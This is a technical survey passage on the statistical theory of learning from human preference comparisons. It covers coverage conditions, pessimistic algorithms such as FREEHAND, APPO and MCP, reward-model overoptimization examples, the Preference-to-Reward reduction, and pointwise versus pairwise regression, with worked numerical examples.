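A guarantee for the policy that simply maximizes the learned reward therefore needs all-policy coverage, meaning a limit on the largest coefficient of any policy in the class. If π_ref gives the best response with probability 0.01 and some other response with probability one in a million, the coefficient for the best policy is 100, but the all-policy coefficient is at least a million. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) note in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that once the reward model is fixed, their bound needs all-policy coverage whichever algorithm then trains the policy. Pessimism controls the second bracket by evaluating each policy under its own least favorable reward, so single-policy coverage is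 enough.

Under single-policy coverage, the comparison policy need not be optimal. For example, a policy that draws ten responses from π_ref and keeps the one with the highest reward gives any response at most ten times as often as π_ref does, so its worst-case ratio is at most 10 for any reward function. A dataset too small to guarantee performance close to the optimum may still guarantee performance close to that of this policy.

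### Low average error with high regret

In the earlier example with three responses, an accurate reward model led to a bad policy because nobody had compared one of the responses. The same can happen when the data include every response, if one is rare. Suppose π_ref gives a good response with reward 1 almost always and a bad response with reward 0 with probability 0.0001. The reward model scores the good response correctly but assigns the bad one a reward of 2. Only one comparison in 5,000 contains both, so the root-mean-square error in reward differences is 0.028, but the policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives the bad response. If the bad response has probability 10⁻⁸, the error falls to 0.00028 and the policy still always gives the bad response.

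Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. They also proved that for any fixed error level, there are data distributions under which a reward model with that error can still produce high regret. In the simple case of one prompt whose responses all have probability at least p, the regret is at most E/√p, where E is the expected error. At p = 0.0001, this bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 only if E is 0.001 or less.

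Whether a KL penalty helps can depend on its weight β. In the example where the reference policy gives the bad response with probability 0.0001, the penalized policy gives it 1.5% of the time at β = 0.2 and almost always at β = 0.05. Fluri and colleagues show that such failures remain possible with regularization.

The coverage bounds above also assume realizability, meaning that some function in the reward class matches the true reward. Without it, the best fit depends on where the data lie. Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, while the reward class contains only linear functions of length. If most of the reference policy's responses are shorter than 300 words, even unlimited comparisons produce a reward that favors length, and training pushes the policy past 300 words. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)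 describes overoptimization in this way: a reward model fitted to the initial policy's outputs need not be the best fit for a later policy's outputs, so training may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited data.

### Steps and whole trajectories

When people compare trajectories of H steps, one can measure coverage per step or per trajectory. The per-step coefficient compares how often the target policy takes an action in a state with how often that action and state appear in the data, and is the largest such ratio over all steps, states and actions. The per-trajectory coefficient is the largest such ratio for whole trajectories, and can be exponentially larger. If the data contain the target policy's action half the time at each of 20 steps, independently, the per-step coefficient is 2 and the per-trajectory coefficient is 2²⁰, about a million.

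Zhan and colleagues proved that per-step coverage is not enough in general. Their construction has one state and two actions, L and R, and only the last two steps matter. The table shows an evenly split version.

| Last two actions | Share of the data | Total reward, case 1 | Total reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, R | half | 1 | 1 |
| R, L | half | 1 | 1 |
| L, L | none | 2 | 0 |
| R, R | none | 0 | 2 |

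In case 1, L earns 1 at each of the two steps and R earns nothing. In case 2, R earns 1 at each step and L earns nothing. Each action appears in half the data at each step, so the per-step coefficient is 2. But every compared trajectory has a total reward of 1 in both cases, so each label is equally likely to favor either trajectory and cannot help the learner tell the cases apart. Any policy's total rewards in the two cases add up to 2, while the best policy for each case earns 2 in that case. The learner therefore earns an average of 1 less than the best policy across the two cases, however many comparisons people make.

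A companion result shows that some dependence on per-trajectory coverage is unavoidable. With N comparisons and a per-trajectory coefficient of C, the worst-case suboptimality is at least of order √((C − 1)/N) when N is large.

Jia and colleagues nevertheless proved that per-step coverage suffices if the total reward is a sum over steps and the data come from a Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone. The mean square error of the total reward under the target policy is then at most about H³ times the per-step coefficient times the error under the data policy.

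The proof uses the fact that the past and future are independent given the current state. Errors before and after that state can cancel reliably only if both are nearly constant. Otherwise the total error varies, which shows up in the comparisons. States where either error varies substantially are rare in the data, and the target policy visits them more often by at most a factor of the per-step coefficient.

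The two theorems do not conflict, because no Markov policy could have produced the dataset in the table. With a single state, a Markov policy chooses its last two actions independently, so if L and R are equally likely at each step, a quarter of the trajectories end in L, L. Comparing these with trajectories that end in L, R quickly reveals which case is true.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) used a pessimistic algorithm to extend the positive result to single-policy coverage. For additive rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the main term of their bound has order H²√(C/n), where C is the per-step coefficient of the best policy. This term is multiplied by constants that depend on the choice model over total rewards from 0 to H. Over that range, the flat ends of the logistic curve can make these constants very large.

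Additivity is essential. Ren and Xie also study tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, such as a proof. In the problems they construct, the per-step coefficient is at most 2, but the label is informative for only an exponentially small share of trajectories. With 20 steps, bringing the expected suboptimality below 1/8 takes at least 262,000 trajectories. Their theorem assumes the learner sees whether each trajectory succeeded. Comparisons can't make the problem easier, because a learner who knows both outcomes can simulate the comparison.

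For language models that treat each token as an action, covering steps is equivalent to covering trajectories. Jia and colleagues point out that covering the last step means covering the whole response, because the state contains all the preceding text.

Asking people about individual actions avoids the need to cover whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues analyze comparisons of two actions in the same state, judged by the total reward that would follow if the agent acted optimally afterwards. The data need only include the states and actions of the best policy, with the alternative action drawn from all those available. However, these comparisons are harder to judge, because the person must know how well each choice could turn out.

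### Choosing which offline pairs to label

Coverage depends on which pairs are labeled, and a developer with a large store of unlabeled outputs can choose those pairs. If 100 of 10,000 stored responses are of a rare kind, random pairing puts that kind in about 2% of comparisons, but the developer can put it in half of them without generating new responses. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues suggest labeling the pair whose feature difference is least covered by earlier comparisons. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) describes an early system that chose which snippets of stored trajectories a person would compare.

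Covering every direction uses labels to tell bad policies apart. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sim-OPRL, an algorithm designed to avoid this. It first learns a model of the environment from unlabeled trajectories. It then lists the policies that would be optimal under some reward function consistent with the labels so far, and picks the two for which the preference between their trajectories is most uncertain. It simulates a trajectory from each and asks which is preferred.

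Their bound for labeling stored trajectories has one term for errors in the environment model and another for errors in the reward, each multiplied by its own coverage coefficient. Labeling simulated trajectories instead removes the coefficient from the reward term, because the algorithm requests labels for trajectories that the candidate policies generate. The environment term remains, and if it contributes an error ε_T, reaching a total error of ε takes on the order of 1/(ε − ε_T)² labels. No number of labels guarantees an error below ε_T.

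Pace and colleagues counted the preferences needed to come within 20 points of the best return, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over six runs:

| Environment | Random stored pairs | Most uncertain stored pairs | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem (Star MDP) | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 |
| Simulated running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 |
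| Simulated sepsis treatment | not reached | 642 | 225 |

The advantage over uncertainty sampling was largest in the small test problem and the sepsis simulation, and modest elsewhere. In the small test problem, both methods needed fewer labels when the stored trajectories came from a better policy, unless that policy was fully optimal. Trajectories from a fully optimal policy were too similar for comparisons between them to improve the reward model much.

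For text, the environment model is exact because each step only appends a token. Simulating a trajectory then means generating a new response, so the method becomes a form of online data collection.

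## Pessimism: choosing a policy when coverage is partial

In the four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues, a learner that maximizes the MLE reward can fail even when the data cover the best policy well.

### One misleading label

The problem has a single prompt and true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every response and has a weight only because the paper requires the weights to sum to zero. The weight vector may have length at most 2.

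| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

People compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. A and B differ only in the second feature, so for large n the data determine the second weight accurately. B and C differ only in the first feature, so only one label gives information about the first weight. B's reward is 1 lower than C's, but under the Bradley–Terry model the label favors B with probability σ(−1), or about 27%.

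If B wins, increasing the first weight always makes the data more probable, so the MLE raises it until the weight vector reaches its maximum length. The last column of the table shows the result for large n. The best response is D, and the data measure its advantage over C well, but the greedy policy picks A and loses 1.0. Lemma 3.1 still holds because, at n = 10,000, the error of 2.4 in the first weight contributes only 0.024 to the root-mean-square error over the compared pairs.

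Theorem 3.9 states that the expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every n > 1, but the proof in the appendix covers only n > 500. The proof multiplies the 0.26 chance that B beats C by a 0.5 chance that the second weight stays small, which gives 0.13. The second condition is unnecessary. Whenever the first learned weight is positive, A scores higher than D and B scores higher than C, so the greedy policy picks A or B and loses at least 1. Given that B beat C, the first weight is positive unless A wins almost all its comparisons with B, in which case the length limit forces a trade-off between the two weights. The probability that A wins that many is at most 2.1%, reached at n = 7 when A wins all six. The expected suboptimality is therefore at least 0.269 × 0.979, or 0.26, for every n > 1, which proves the theorem.

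The appendix also gives the coverage factor of D as n/(n − 1), but it should be √(n/(n − 1)). Both are close to 1 for large n, so the conclusion does not change.

The example depends on B and C being compared only once, however large n grows. If people compared them 11 times, B would win a majority only 5% of the time. The failure is therefore a small-sample error, even though the dataset is large. A reward model with thousands of features can have many directions that only a few labels help estimate, and maximizing the learned reward favors the directions where those labels happened to push the estimate too high.

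### Maximizing the lowest plausible value

The pessimistic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues starts from the same MLE, θ̂. It forms a confidence set of all weight vectors whose distance from θ̂, in the weighted norm of Lemma 3.1, is at most the lemma's bound. Call this bound f, write A for Σ_D + λI, and let φ̄(π) be the average features of a policy's responses. The lowest value of the policy over the confidence set, measured relative to the reference vector v, is

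Ĵ(π) = θ̂·(φ̄(π) − v) − f · ‖A^(−1/2)(φ̄(π) − v)‖.

The algorithm returns the policy with the largest Ĵ(π). (The formula ignores the limit on the length of the weights. This can only make the value lower, so it remains a valid lower bound.)

In the four-response problem, let v be the features of C and set λ = 0. By the argument in the proof of Lemma 3.1, a radius of about 18/√n gives at least 95% confidence for large n. If B beats C, the values are as follows.

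| Response | Learned reward | Lowest value, n = 10,000 | Lowest value, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.46 | −16.5 | −16.5 |
| B | 1.36 | −16.6 | −16.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.04 |

The penalties for A and B stay at 18 however often people compare those two responses with each other, because their reward relative to C depends on one label. The penalty for D shrinks as 1/√n. The pessimistic policy therefore picks C, at a loss of 0.1, until n reaches about 32,000, and then switches to D.

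The general bound takes only a few lines to prove. Let J′(π) be the true value of a policy minus θ*·v, a constant that cancels in comparisons. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J′(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J′(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence set contains θ*, and then the third bracket is at most zero too, since a minimum over the set cannot exceed the value at θ*. The first bracket equals (θ* − θ̂)·(φ̄(π*) − v) plus the penalty for π*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each of these is at most f times the coverage factor, so

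J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f · ‖A^(−1/2)(φ̄(π*) − v)‖.

This is the estimation error times the coverage of one policy. The overview *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) states more generally that a learner maximizing lower confidence bounds falls short of the optimal policy by at most the amount it underestimates that policy's value.

Zhu and colleagues proved a lower bound that matches the upper bound in n, d and Λ, but not in κ. Among problems whose coverage factor is at most Λ, every algorithm has a worst-case suboptimality of at least order Λ√(d/n) once n is large enough. Their construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each. On each prompt, the first response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second. People compare each of these with the third, but only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the first response. That leaves about 6n/(dΛ²) informative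 labels per prompt, too few to detect a gap much smaller than Λ√(d/n). An algorithm that cannot determine which response is better loses about that gap on a constant share of the prompts.

### FREEHAND and general reward classes

The ellipsoid around θ̂ exists only for linear rewards. FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, instead uses a confidence set containing every reward function whose total log-likelihood is within ζ of the maximum. For a finite class R, ζ = log(|R|/δ) is enough to keep the true reward in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, ζ is 16.8, so the set can include reward functions under which the observed choices are up to 20 million times less probable than under the MLE.

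FREEHAND then returns the policy that maximizes

min over r in the confidence set of ( E_π[r] − E_μ[r] ),

where μ is a baseline distribution, such as the one that produced the data, and takes the place of the reference vector v. The three-bracket argument carries over, with the general coverage coefficient C_r of the previous section in place of the linear factor. With probability at least 1 − δ,

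J(π_target) − J(π̂) ≤ C_r · κ · √( c · log(N(1/n)/δ) / n ),

where c is a constant and N(1/n) is the bracketing number. For linear rewards this recovers the bound of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithms.

The baseline also gives a safety guarantee. Its advantage over itself is zero under every reward function, so the chosen policy's lowest advantage is at least zero. If the confidence set contains the true reward, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline for any amount of data. This is why the pessimistic policy stays with C at first in the four-response problem. If the developer estimates the baseline's average reward from samples, the guarantee weakens by a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n).

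When nobody knows how the environment responds to actions, FREEHAND also builds a likelihood-based confidence set of transition models and minimizes over both sets. The bound gains a second term of order

H · r_max · C_P · √( log(H · N_P/δ) / n ),

where r_max is the largest total reward, N_P is the bracketing number of the transition models and C_P measures how well the data cover the states and actions of the target policy. For language models this term is zero.

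Pessimism is not always needed. When people compare single actions in the same state, Zhan and colleagues choose the action with the highest estimated advantage. This works because they require data on every available action. If the best action always leads the others by a fixed gap, the suboptimality shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

### The minimum over a class of neural networks

For linear rewards, Ĵ is a concave function of the policy's average features, so standard methods can maximize it. For a neural network, the confidence set contains every setting of the weights that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the setting that gives the policy its lowest value. Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general. Pace and colleagues use the same kind of set in their theorems on choosing labels, but they assume there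 is no optimization error.

The objection is serious because an incomplete search misses some unfavorable reward functions and so overestimates the policy's lowest value. If the search always came within η of the true minimum, the suboptimality bound would rise by only η, but nobody can measure η for a large network.

An ensemble is the simplest substitute. The developer trains several reward models and scores each response by their lowest score, or by their average minus a multiple of their spread. The proof's bound on the third bracket is then no longer guaranteed, because it requires the true reward to lie in the set over which the learner minimizes, and a handful of networks may all overrate the same response. In the four-response problem, logistic regressions from different random starting weights all converge to the same θ̂, so the ensemble has no spread and picks A. Training each member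 on a random resample of the data helps somewhat, because about 37% of the resamples leave out the misleading label. With five models, though, all five resamples still include it about 10% of the time.

Penalties replace the search with a number subtracted from the reward. Pace and colleagues subtract, for each trajectory, the largest disagreement about its reward within the confidence set. This keeps a guarantee, but computing the disagreement still requires searching the same set. With a frozen network and a linear last layer, the penalty can be computed exactly from the data covariance. The theorem then requires the true reward to be linear in the frozen features, and its radius is often too large to use. For 4,096 features and 33,000 comparisons, the radius is at least 1.4 before multiplying by the unknown constant C, so in practice a developer would tune a smaller multiplier and give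 up the stated confidence level.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT's training also acts as a form of pessimism. But this penalty depends only on a response's probability under the reference policy, not on how many comparisons support its score. Suppose the reference policy gives the four responses equal probability and β = 1. If B beats C, the penalized policy raises the combined probability of A and B from 50% to 80%, and more comparisons of A with B do not lower it.

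The KL penalty can replace pessimism if the data come from the reference policy and β is not too small. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that maximizing the MLE reward without pessimism achieves the 1/ε rate on the KL-penalized objective. The proof relies on every candidate for the optimal policy having a bounded likelihood ratio to the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, this ratio is at most e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. The bound helps only when the comparisons cover the reference policy's responses, which those in the four-response dataset do not.

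Zhu and colleagues also mention Conservative Q-Learning, a popular method for numeric rewards that adds a term to the training loss to lower the predicted value of the policy's actions relative to actions in the data. It was a heuristic for several years, but *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proved a single-policy guarantee for one version of it, with an error of order 1/√n when the two parts of the loss have suitable weights. The theorem assumes that the function class is closed under the updates that compute future values. It also assumes that the data include numeric rewards, so it does not cover learning from comparisons.

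### Training the reward against the policy

Adversarial training implements the minimization as a game between a reward network and a policy. In the version Zhan and colleagues describe, a penalty replaces the constraint on the log-likelihood. The reward network takes gradient steps to lower the current policy's value relative to the baseline's, while the penalty discourages rewards that fit the preference labels poorly. The policy takes gradient steps to raise its value under that reward. Zhan and colleagues give no guarantee for this version.

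Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the theorem does not carry over to a likelihood penalty unless the penalty's weight is chosen carefully. The likelihood is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small change in the reward function lowers the average log-likelihood only in proportion to the square of the change, while it lowers the policy's value in proportion to the change itself. The adversary therefore always gains by moving away from the MLE. If the weight on the average log-likelihood is fixed, the resulting bias does not disappear as data accumulate, so the weight has to grow roughly as √n.

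Their algorithm, APPO, uses a penalty without this flat region. Let D(r) be the average absolute difference between r and the MLE reward r̂ in the reward gap of two trajectories from the data. The adversary minimizes

E_π[r] − E_μ[r] + λ · D(r).

Computing D(r) takes no labels beyond those used to fit r̂. Suppose the data cover the target policy well enough that replacing r̂ by r changes its advantage over the baseline by at most C · D(r). If λ is at least C, the adversary gains nothing by leaving r̂ when it faces the target policy. Against the learned policy, the adversary could always choose the true reward r*, so the learned policy's value in the game is at most its true advantage plus λ · D(r*). Putting these facts together gives

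J(π_target) − J(π̂) ≤ (C + λ) · D(r*),

and the likelihood argument bounds D(r*). The guarantee again has the form of error times coverage, with no explicit confidence set. In exchange, the developer must choose λ without knowing C.

When the environment is unknown, APPO also has to learn a value function, and the true values must lie in its class. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, remove this requirement. Their algorithm, MCP, lets the adversary choose both a reward function and a transition model, with a separate penalty for moving each away from its maximum likelihood fit. After each choice, the policy shifts probability towards actions with high expected reward under the adversary's models. The algorithm repeats this T times and returns a uniform mixture of the policies. The suboptimality is at most of order

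R · √(log|A| / T) + κ · R · C_R · √(log(N_R/δ) / n) + R · H · (C_P + M_P) · √(log(N_P/δ) / n),

where R is the largest total reward, |A| is the number of actions, N_R and N_P are bracketing numbers, and C_R and C_P measure how well the data cover the target policy. This gives a sample complexity of order 1/ε², while Wang and Zhou quote a bound for APPO that has a term of order 1/ε⁴.

They describe MCP as the first such algorithm to be both sample-efficient and tractable under partial coverage with unknown dynamics, but the theorem supports a weaker claim. It assumes that the adversary finds an exact minimum in every round, the step that made FREEHAND intractable. They call MCP tractable because a developer can approximate this step with gradient descent. The prescribed penalty weights also depend on unknown coverage coefficients. M_P depends on the transition errors under all policies visited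 during training, so covering the target policy is not enough to keep the last term small. That term vanishes for language models, so this last limitation does not apply to them.

Averaging absolute errors also makes the coverage coefficient larger. If the reward class is unrestricted and the reference policy gives the best response with probability 0.01, C_R is 50, while the coefficient in FREEHAND's bound is 7.0. With C_R, the bound requires about 50 times as many comparisons.

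Wang and Zhou tested MCP on eight simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 or 1,000 human preferences and three random seeds. MCP had the best average rank among the preference-based methods, 2.25, against 2.81 for APPO and 2.88 for MR, an older method that trains an ordinary reward model. But averaging the success rates from the same results puts APPO first at 55%, followed by MCP at 51% and MR at 50%. On one sweeping task with 500 preferences, MR succeeded 87% of the time and MCP 11%. These results show that adversarial pessimism can run on real networks, but they give little evidence that it improves on an ordinary reward model overall.

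When Wang and Zhou set the reward penalty to zero in an ablation, the policy made little progress. Under their objective, removing the penalty lets the adversary choose the worst reward function in the whole class, which makes the policy more pessimistic. The result therefore shows that unlimited pessimism hurts performance, although Wang and Zhou take it as a sign that the penalty prevents overoptimistic policies. It doesn't show how much limited pessimism helped. With the penalty in place, its exact weight mattered less on the drawer-opening task, where success stayed between 86% and 99% as the weight varied from 0.1 to 10.

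## Are comparisons harder to learn from than numeric rewards?

Anyone who knows the rewards of two outputs can work out how often people will prefer the first, but nobody can work out the rewards from one choice. A comparison therefore carries less information than a pair of numbers. Wang and colleagues asked whether this makes learning from comparisons a harder problem than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their answer is that it need not, provided that a hidden reward drives the choices and the learner knows the link function, the curve that turns a reward gap into a probability of winning. (For preferences that no reward function can explain, they change the goal itself.)

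### The Preference-to-Reward interface

Their proof converts one problem into the other. An ordinary learning algorithm runs in the environment and requests a numeric reward for each trajectory τ. A program called the Preference-to-Reward interface supplies it:

1. Before training, run a random policy once and keep the result as a baseline trajectory, τ₀. Put every reward function in the class into a plausible set.
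2. When the algorithm requests a reward for τ, check whether τ already has a label. If it does, return the same label.
3. Otherwise, find the two plausible reward functions that disagree most about the gap r(τ) − r(τ₀).
4. If they differ by less than 2ε₀, return the gap under any plausible function, without asking anyone.
5. If they differ by more, have people compare τ with τ₀ m times. Return the gap x for which σ(x) is closest to the share of comparisons that τ won.
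6. Record this measured gap, and drop every reward function whose squared errors on the recorded gaps add up to more than ε₀²/4.

For example, if τ wins 73% of its comparisons in step 5, its label is 1. Every label is relative to the baseline, but this shift does not change which policy is best. When people compare single actions instead, the shift applies at every step and is harmless only because all episodes have the same length. A language model would need a baseline response for each prompt.

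Theorem 4 assumes an algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best after C(ε, δ) episodes, even if every reward label is off by as much as g(ε). With the interface in place of numeric rewards, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ, it needs

the same C(ε, δ) episodes, and about κ²d² / g(ε)² human judgments,

up to logarithms. (The paper has d²/(α²g(ε)²), where α is 1/κ.) Here d is the eluder dimension of the reward class (roughly the number of features for a linear reward), counted in its original form as the largest number of trajectories in a row that can each surprise the learner.

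The proof bounds the number of times step 5 runs. Step 5 runs only when two plausible functions differ by at least 2ε₀, so at least one of them has an error of at least ε₀ on τ even though it fits all the recorded gaps. This can happen at most d times. Small errors in the d recorded gaps can add up, so each gap must be accurate to about ε₀/(4√d), which takes on the order of κ²d/ε₀² comparisons per gap. Multiplying by d and setting ε₀ = g(ε)/2 gives the bound.

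In the theorem, the number of judgments does not grow with the number of episodes, as it would if people labeled every trajectory, but it can still exceed the number of episodes. In a tabular problem with 100 state-action pairs, 10 steps and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the bounds give about 260 judgments per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms. Most of this comes from two steps in the proof. One treats a lopsided vote as if it varied as much as an even one, which multiplies the number of judgments by κ. The other allows for errors adding up across trajectories, which multiplies it by 100 here and is unnecessary when each state-action pair has its own reward. Without these two factors, one judgment for every two episodes would be enough.

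The repetition in step 5 is harder to justify. With ten features and g(ε) = 0.1, each recorded gap needs an error of about 0.004. Even near a tie, reducing the standard error to that level takes 256,000 comparisons of the same two trajectories. These comparisons must be independent, so one person cannot supply them. Wang and colleagues also describe a more specialized algorithm, P-OMLE, that compares each new trajectory with the baseline only once. The number of judgments it needs grows linearly with d, but also grows with the difficulty of learning how the environment behaves.

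### Why the algorithm must tolerate wrong rewards

Repeating an action averages out random noise in a numeric reward, but not errors in the interface's labels, because the interface stores each label and returns the same one every time. An algorithm that relies on unbiased rewards could therefore settle on the wrong policy.

Every tabular algorithm tolerates an error of up to ε/(4H) in each step's reward, as long as it is run to accuracy ε/2. Errors of that size change the value of any policy over H steps by at most ε/4, so a policy within ε/2 of the best under the wrong rewards is within ε of the best under the true ones. Wang and colleagues note that many algorithms with linear function approximation have a similar tolerance, smaller by a factor polynomial in d and H.

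For any other algorithm, the paper gives a conversion that replaces each reward r with a random reward of either 2H or −2H whose average is r. Changing r by 1/C barely changes the probabilities of the two values, and over C episodes the probability of any sequence of these rewards changes by a factor of at most e. The algorithm's chance of failure therefore at most triples. But the conversion gives a tolerance of only 1/C, and setting g = 1/C in Theorem 4 gives κ²d²C² judgments. If C grows as 1/ε², the number of judgments grows as 1/ε⁴. The claim that human effort does not depend on the number of episodes therefore holds only for algorithms that already have a better tolerance.

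### Noise in the choices reveals magnitude

Theorem 4 requires a known link function whose slope never falls to zero. Wang and colleagues use two small examples to show that otherwise the best policy can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited comparisons.

When choices are noiseless, people always pick the outcome with the higher reward, so their choices show how the outcomes rank but not how far apart the rewards are. For example, people would make the same choices among three outcomes whether the rewards were 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 1 and 1.5. But the difference matters if an agent must choose between the middle outcome, worth 1, and an even gamble on the other two. The gamble is worth 1.5 in the first case and only 0.75 in the second, so it is the better choice only in the first.

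With logistic noise, the top outcome beats the middle one 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second, so about 30 comparisons are enough to tell which case is true with roughly 95% reliability. As the reward scale grows, choices become more consistent and fall on the flat ends of the logistic curve, where more comparisons are needed to learn the rewards. Perfectly consistent choice is the limit of this process, where κ is infinite and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

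In the second example people are noisy but the link is unknown. Outcome 1 beats outcome 2 in 70% of comparisons, 2 beats 3 in 80%, and 1 beats 3 in 90.3%. The logistic link explains these rates with rewards of 0.85, 0 and −1.39. A link that rises in a straight line up to a gap of 0.3, and about half as steeply beyond it, explains them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble that gives outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and outcome 3 otherwise is slightly worse than outcome 2 under the logistic link and slightly better under the other. (The published proof has the two probabilities the other way round, which makes outcome 2 better under both links. Exchanging them repairs it.)

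This second obstacle weakens when there are more outcomes to compare. If one outcome beats a second as often as the second beats a third, the two gaps in reward are equal under any increasing link function. A long enough series of such equally spaced outcomes would provide a scale for measuring other gaps.

Both examples depend on gambles, where a choice can lead to more than one outcome. If each choice has only one possible outcome and the policy can choose freely, the order of the rewards is enough to determine the best policy. A language model that answers one prompt at a time is close to that situation, but the KL penalty makes the best policy depend on the magnitudes of the rewards as well.

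### One label for a whole trajectory

An agent with numeric rewards usually sees one after every step, whereas a person's comparison of two trajectories provides a single bit for the pair. Pacchiano and colleagues analyzed this kind of feedback for a score that is linear in d known features of the whole trajectory. The features need not be sums over steps. For example, one might record whether a cleaning robot visited every room, so the best next move would depend on where the robot has already been. There are enormously many history-dependent policies, but only those that are optimal for some choice of weights matter, and Pacchiano and colleagues proved that the logarithm of this smaller class's covering number is polynomial.

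In each round their learner runs two policies and receives one label, and its regret is the average shortfall of the two. For an unknown environment with |S| states and |A| actions, the regret over T rounds is of order

(√d + H² + |S|) · √(dT) + √(|S||A|HT),

leaving out logarithms and κ. The product of the first terms, d√T, is the familiar price of learning d weights from noisy feedback, and an agent with numeric rewards pays it too.

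The larger drawback of trajectory labels is that κ grows exponentially with H if each step can earn a reward of up to 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this growth in their bound and conjecture that slopes near the relevant comparisons could replace the smallest slope. A language model's reward does not have to grow with response length, since the reward model scores the finished response once.

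Pacchiano and colleagues use an exploration bonus that nobody knows how to maximize efficiently, even in tabular problems. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this bonus by randomizing the reward. In each round, their algorithm fits the MLE, adds Gaussian noise that is larger in directions the comparisons cover poorly, and runs an ordinary reinforcement-learning routine on the resulting reward. A person then compares a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy. When the goal is a good final policy rather than low regret during learning, the algorithm centers the random reward at zero instead of at the MLE.

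The table follows their comparison with earlier work and omits logarithms.

| Method | Regret over T rounds | Labels for a policy within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic exploration, tabular | κd√T | – |
| Preference-to-Reward interface | – | κ²d³/ε² |
| Randomized exploration | √(κd³T) | κd³/ε² |

The randomized regret bound is smaller than the optimistic one when κ exceeds d. For ten features, the two are about equal at a reward scale of 2, and the randomized bound is 47 times smaller at a scale of 10. The extra √d is typical of random sampling. The last column makes the randomized method look better than it should, because the table leaves out the environment steps needed to rerun the reinforcement-learning routine in every round. The interface needs only a single run of its algorithm.

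Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues, which shows that in the worst case, achieving regret of order √T requires a number of labels proportional to T. This agrees with the interface's bound, because average regret of 1/√T per round corresponds to an accuracy of ε = 1/√T, which makes 1/ε² equal to T.

In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, their algorithms performed nearly as well over ten runs as PPO trained on the true reward. The comparison labels came from that same reward, so the test shows that little was lost by learning from comparisons instead of numeric rewards, at least in one simple task where the researchers controlled the choice model.

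### Discarding the numbers on purpose

Some developers convert numeric ratings into pairs. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies when this helps. It compares pointwise regression, which fits the ratings, with pairwise regression, which fits differences between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt. Unlike a vote for the better response, a rating difference records how much better that response is.

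The case for differences rests on effects that belong to the prompt. Suppose every rating is the sum of a part the reward class can represent, a shift that depends only on the prompt, and noise. Their example of the damage amounts to the following, on a scale from 0 to 8:

| | Rating on prompt 1 | Rating on prompt 2 | Average rating in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 7 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Response B | 6 | 0 | 4.5 |

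Response A is better than response B by 1 on both prompts. In the data, A appears mostly on the prompt with low ratings and B mostly on the prompt with high ratings, three times out of four in each case. The reward class contains two functions, neither of which depends on the prompt. The first scores A higher than B by 1, and the second gives each response its average rating. Pointwise regression selects the second because it is closer to the ratings, and therefore picks B on every prompt. With 100 prompts, the probability of this error is above 99.9%, and more data increase it. Pairwise regression selects the correct function as soon as one prompt has ratings for both responses.

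For a finite reward class R, the bounds show the same effect. Let N_x be the number of prompts, N the total number of ratings, s² the noise variance, M the largest rating and F the largest value of any function in the class. Let A₀ be the smallest mean squared error that any function in the class achieves on the noiseless ratings. After subtracting each prompt's average, the squared error of the learned reward is at most of order

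pointwise: A₀ + [ (F² + FM)/N_x + s²/N ] · log(|R|/δ)

pairwise: [ F²/N_x + (FM + s²)/N ] · log(|R|/δ).

The term A₀ never shrinks. Pairwise regression removes it and also divides FM by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts. The change in divisor matters when the shifts between prompts are much larger than the differences within them. Pairwise regression can do this only because the misfit is the same for all responses to a prompt. For arbitrary misfit, Lee and colleagues prove that every method has a loss of order √(C·A₀) on some problem, where C is a coverage coefficient. A large network that reads the prompt can learn many prompt effects by itself, so the example is most relevant to small or restricted reward models.

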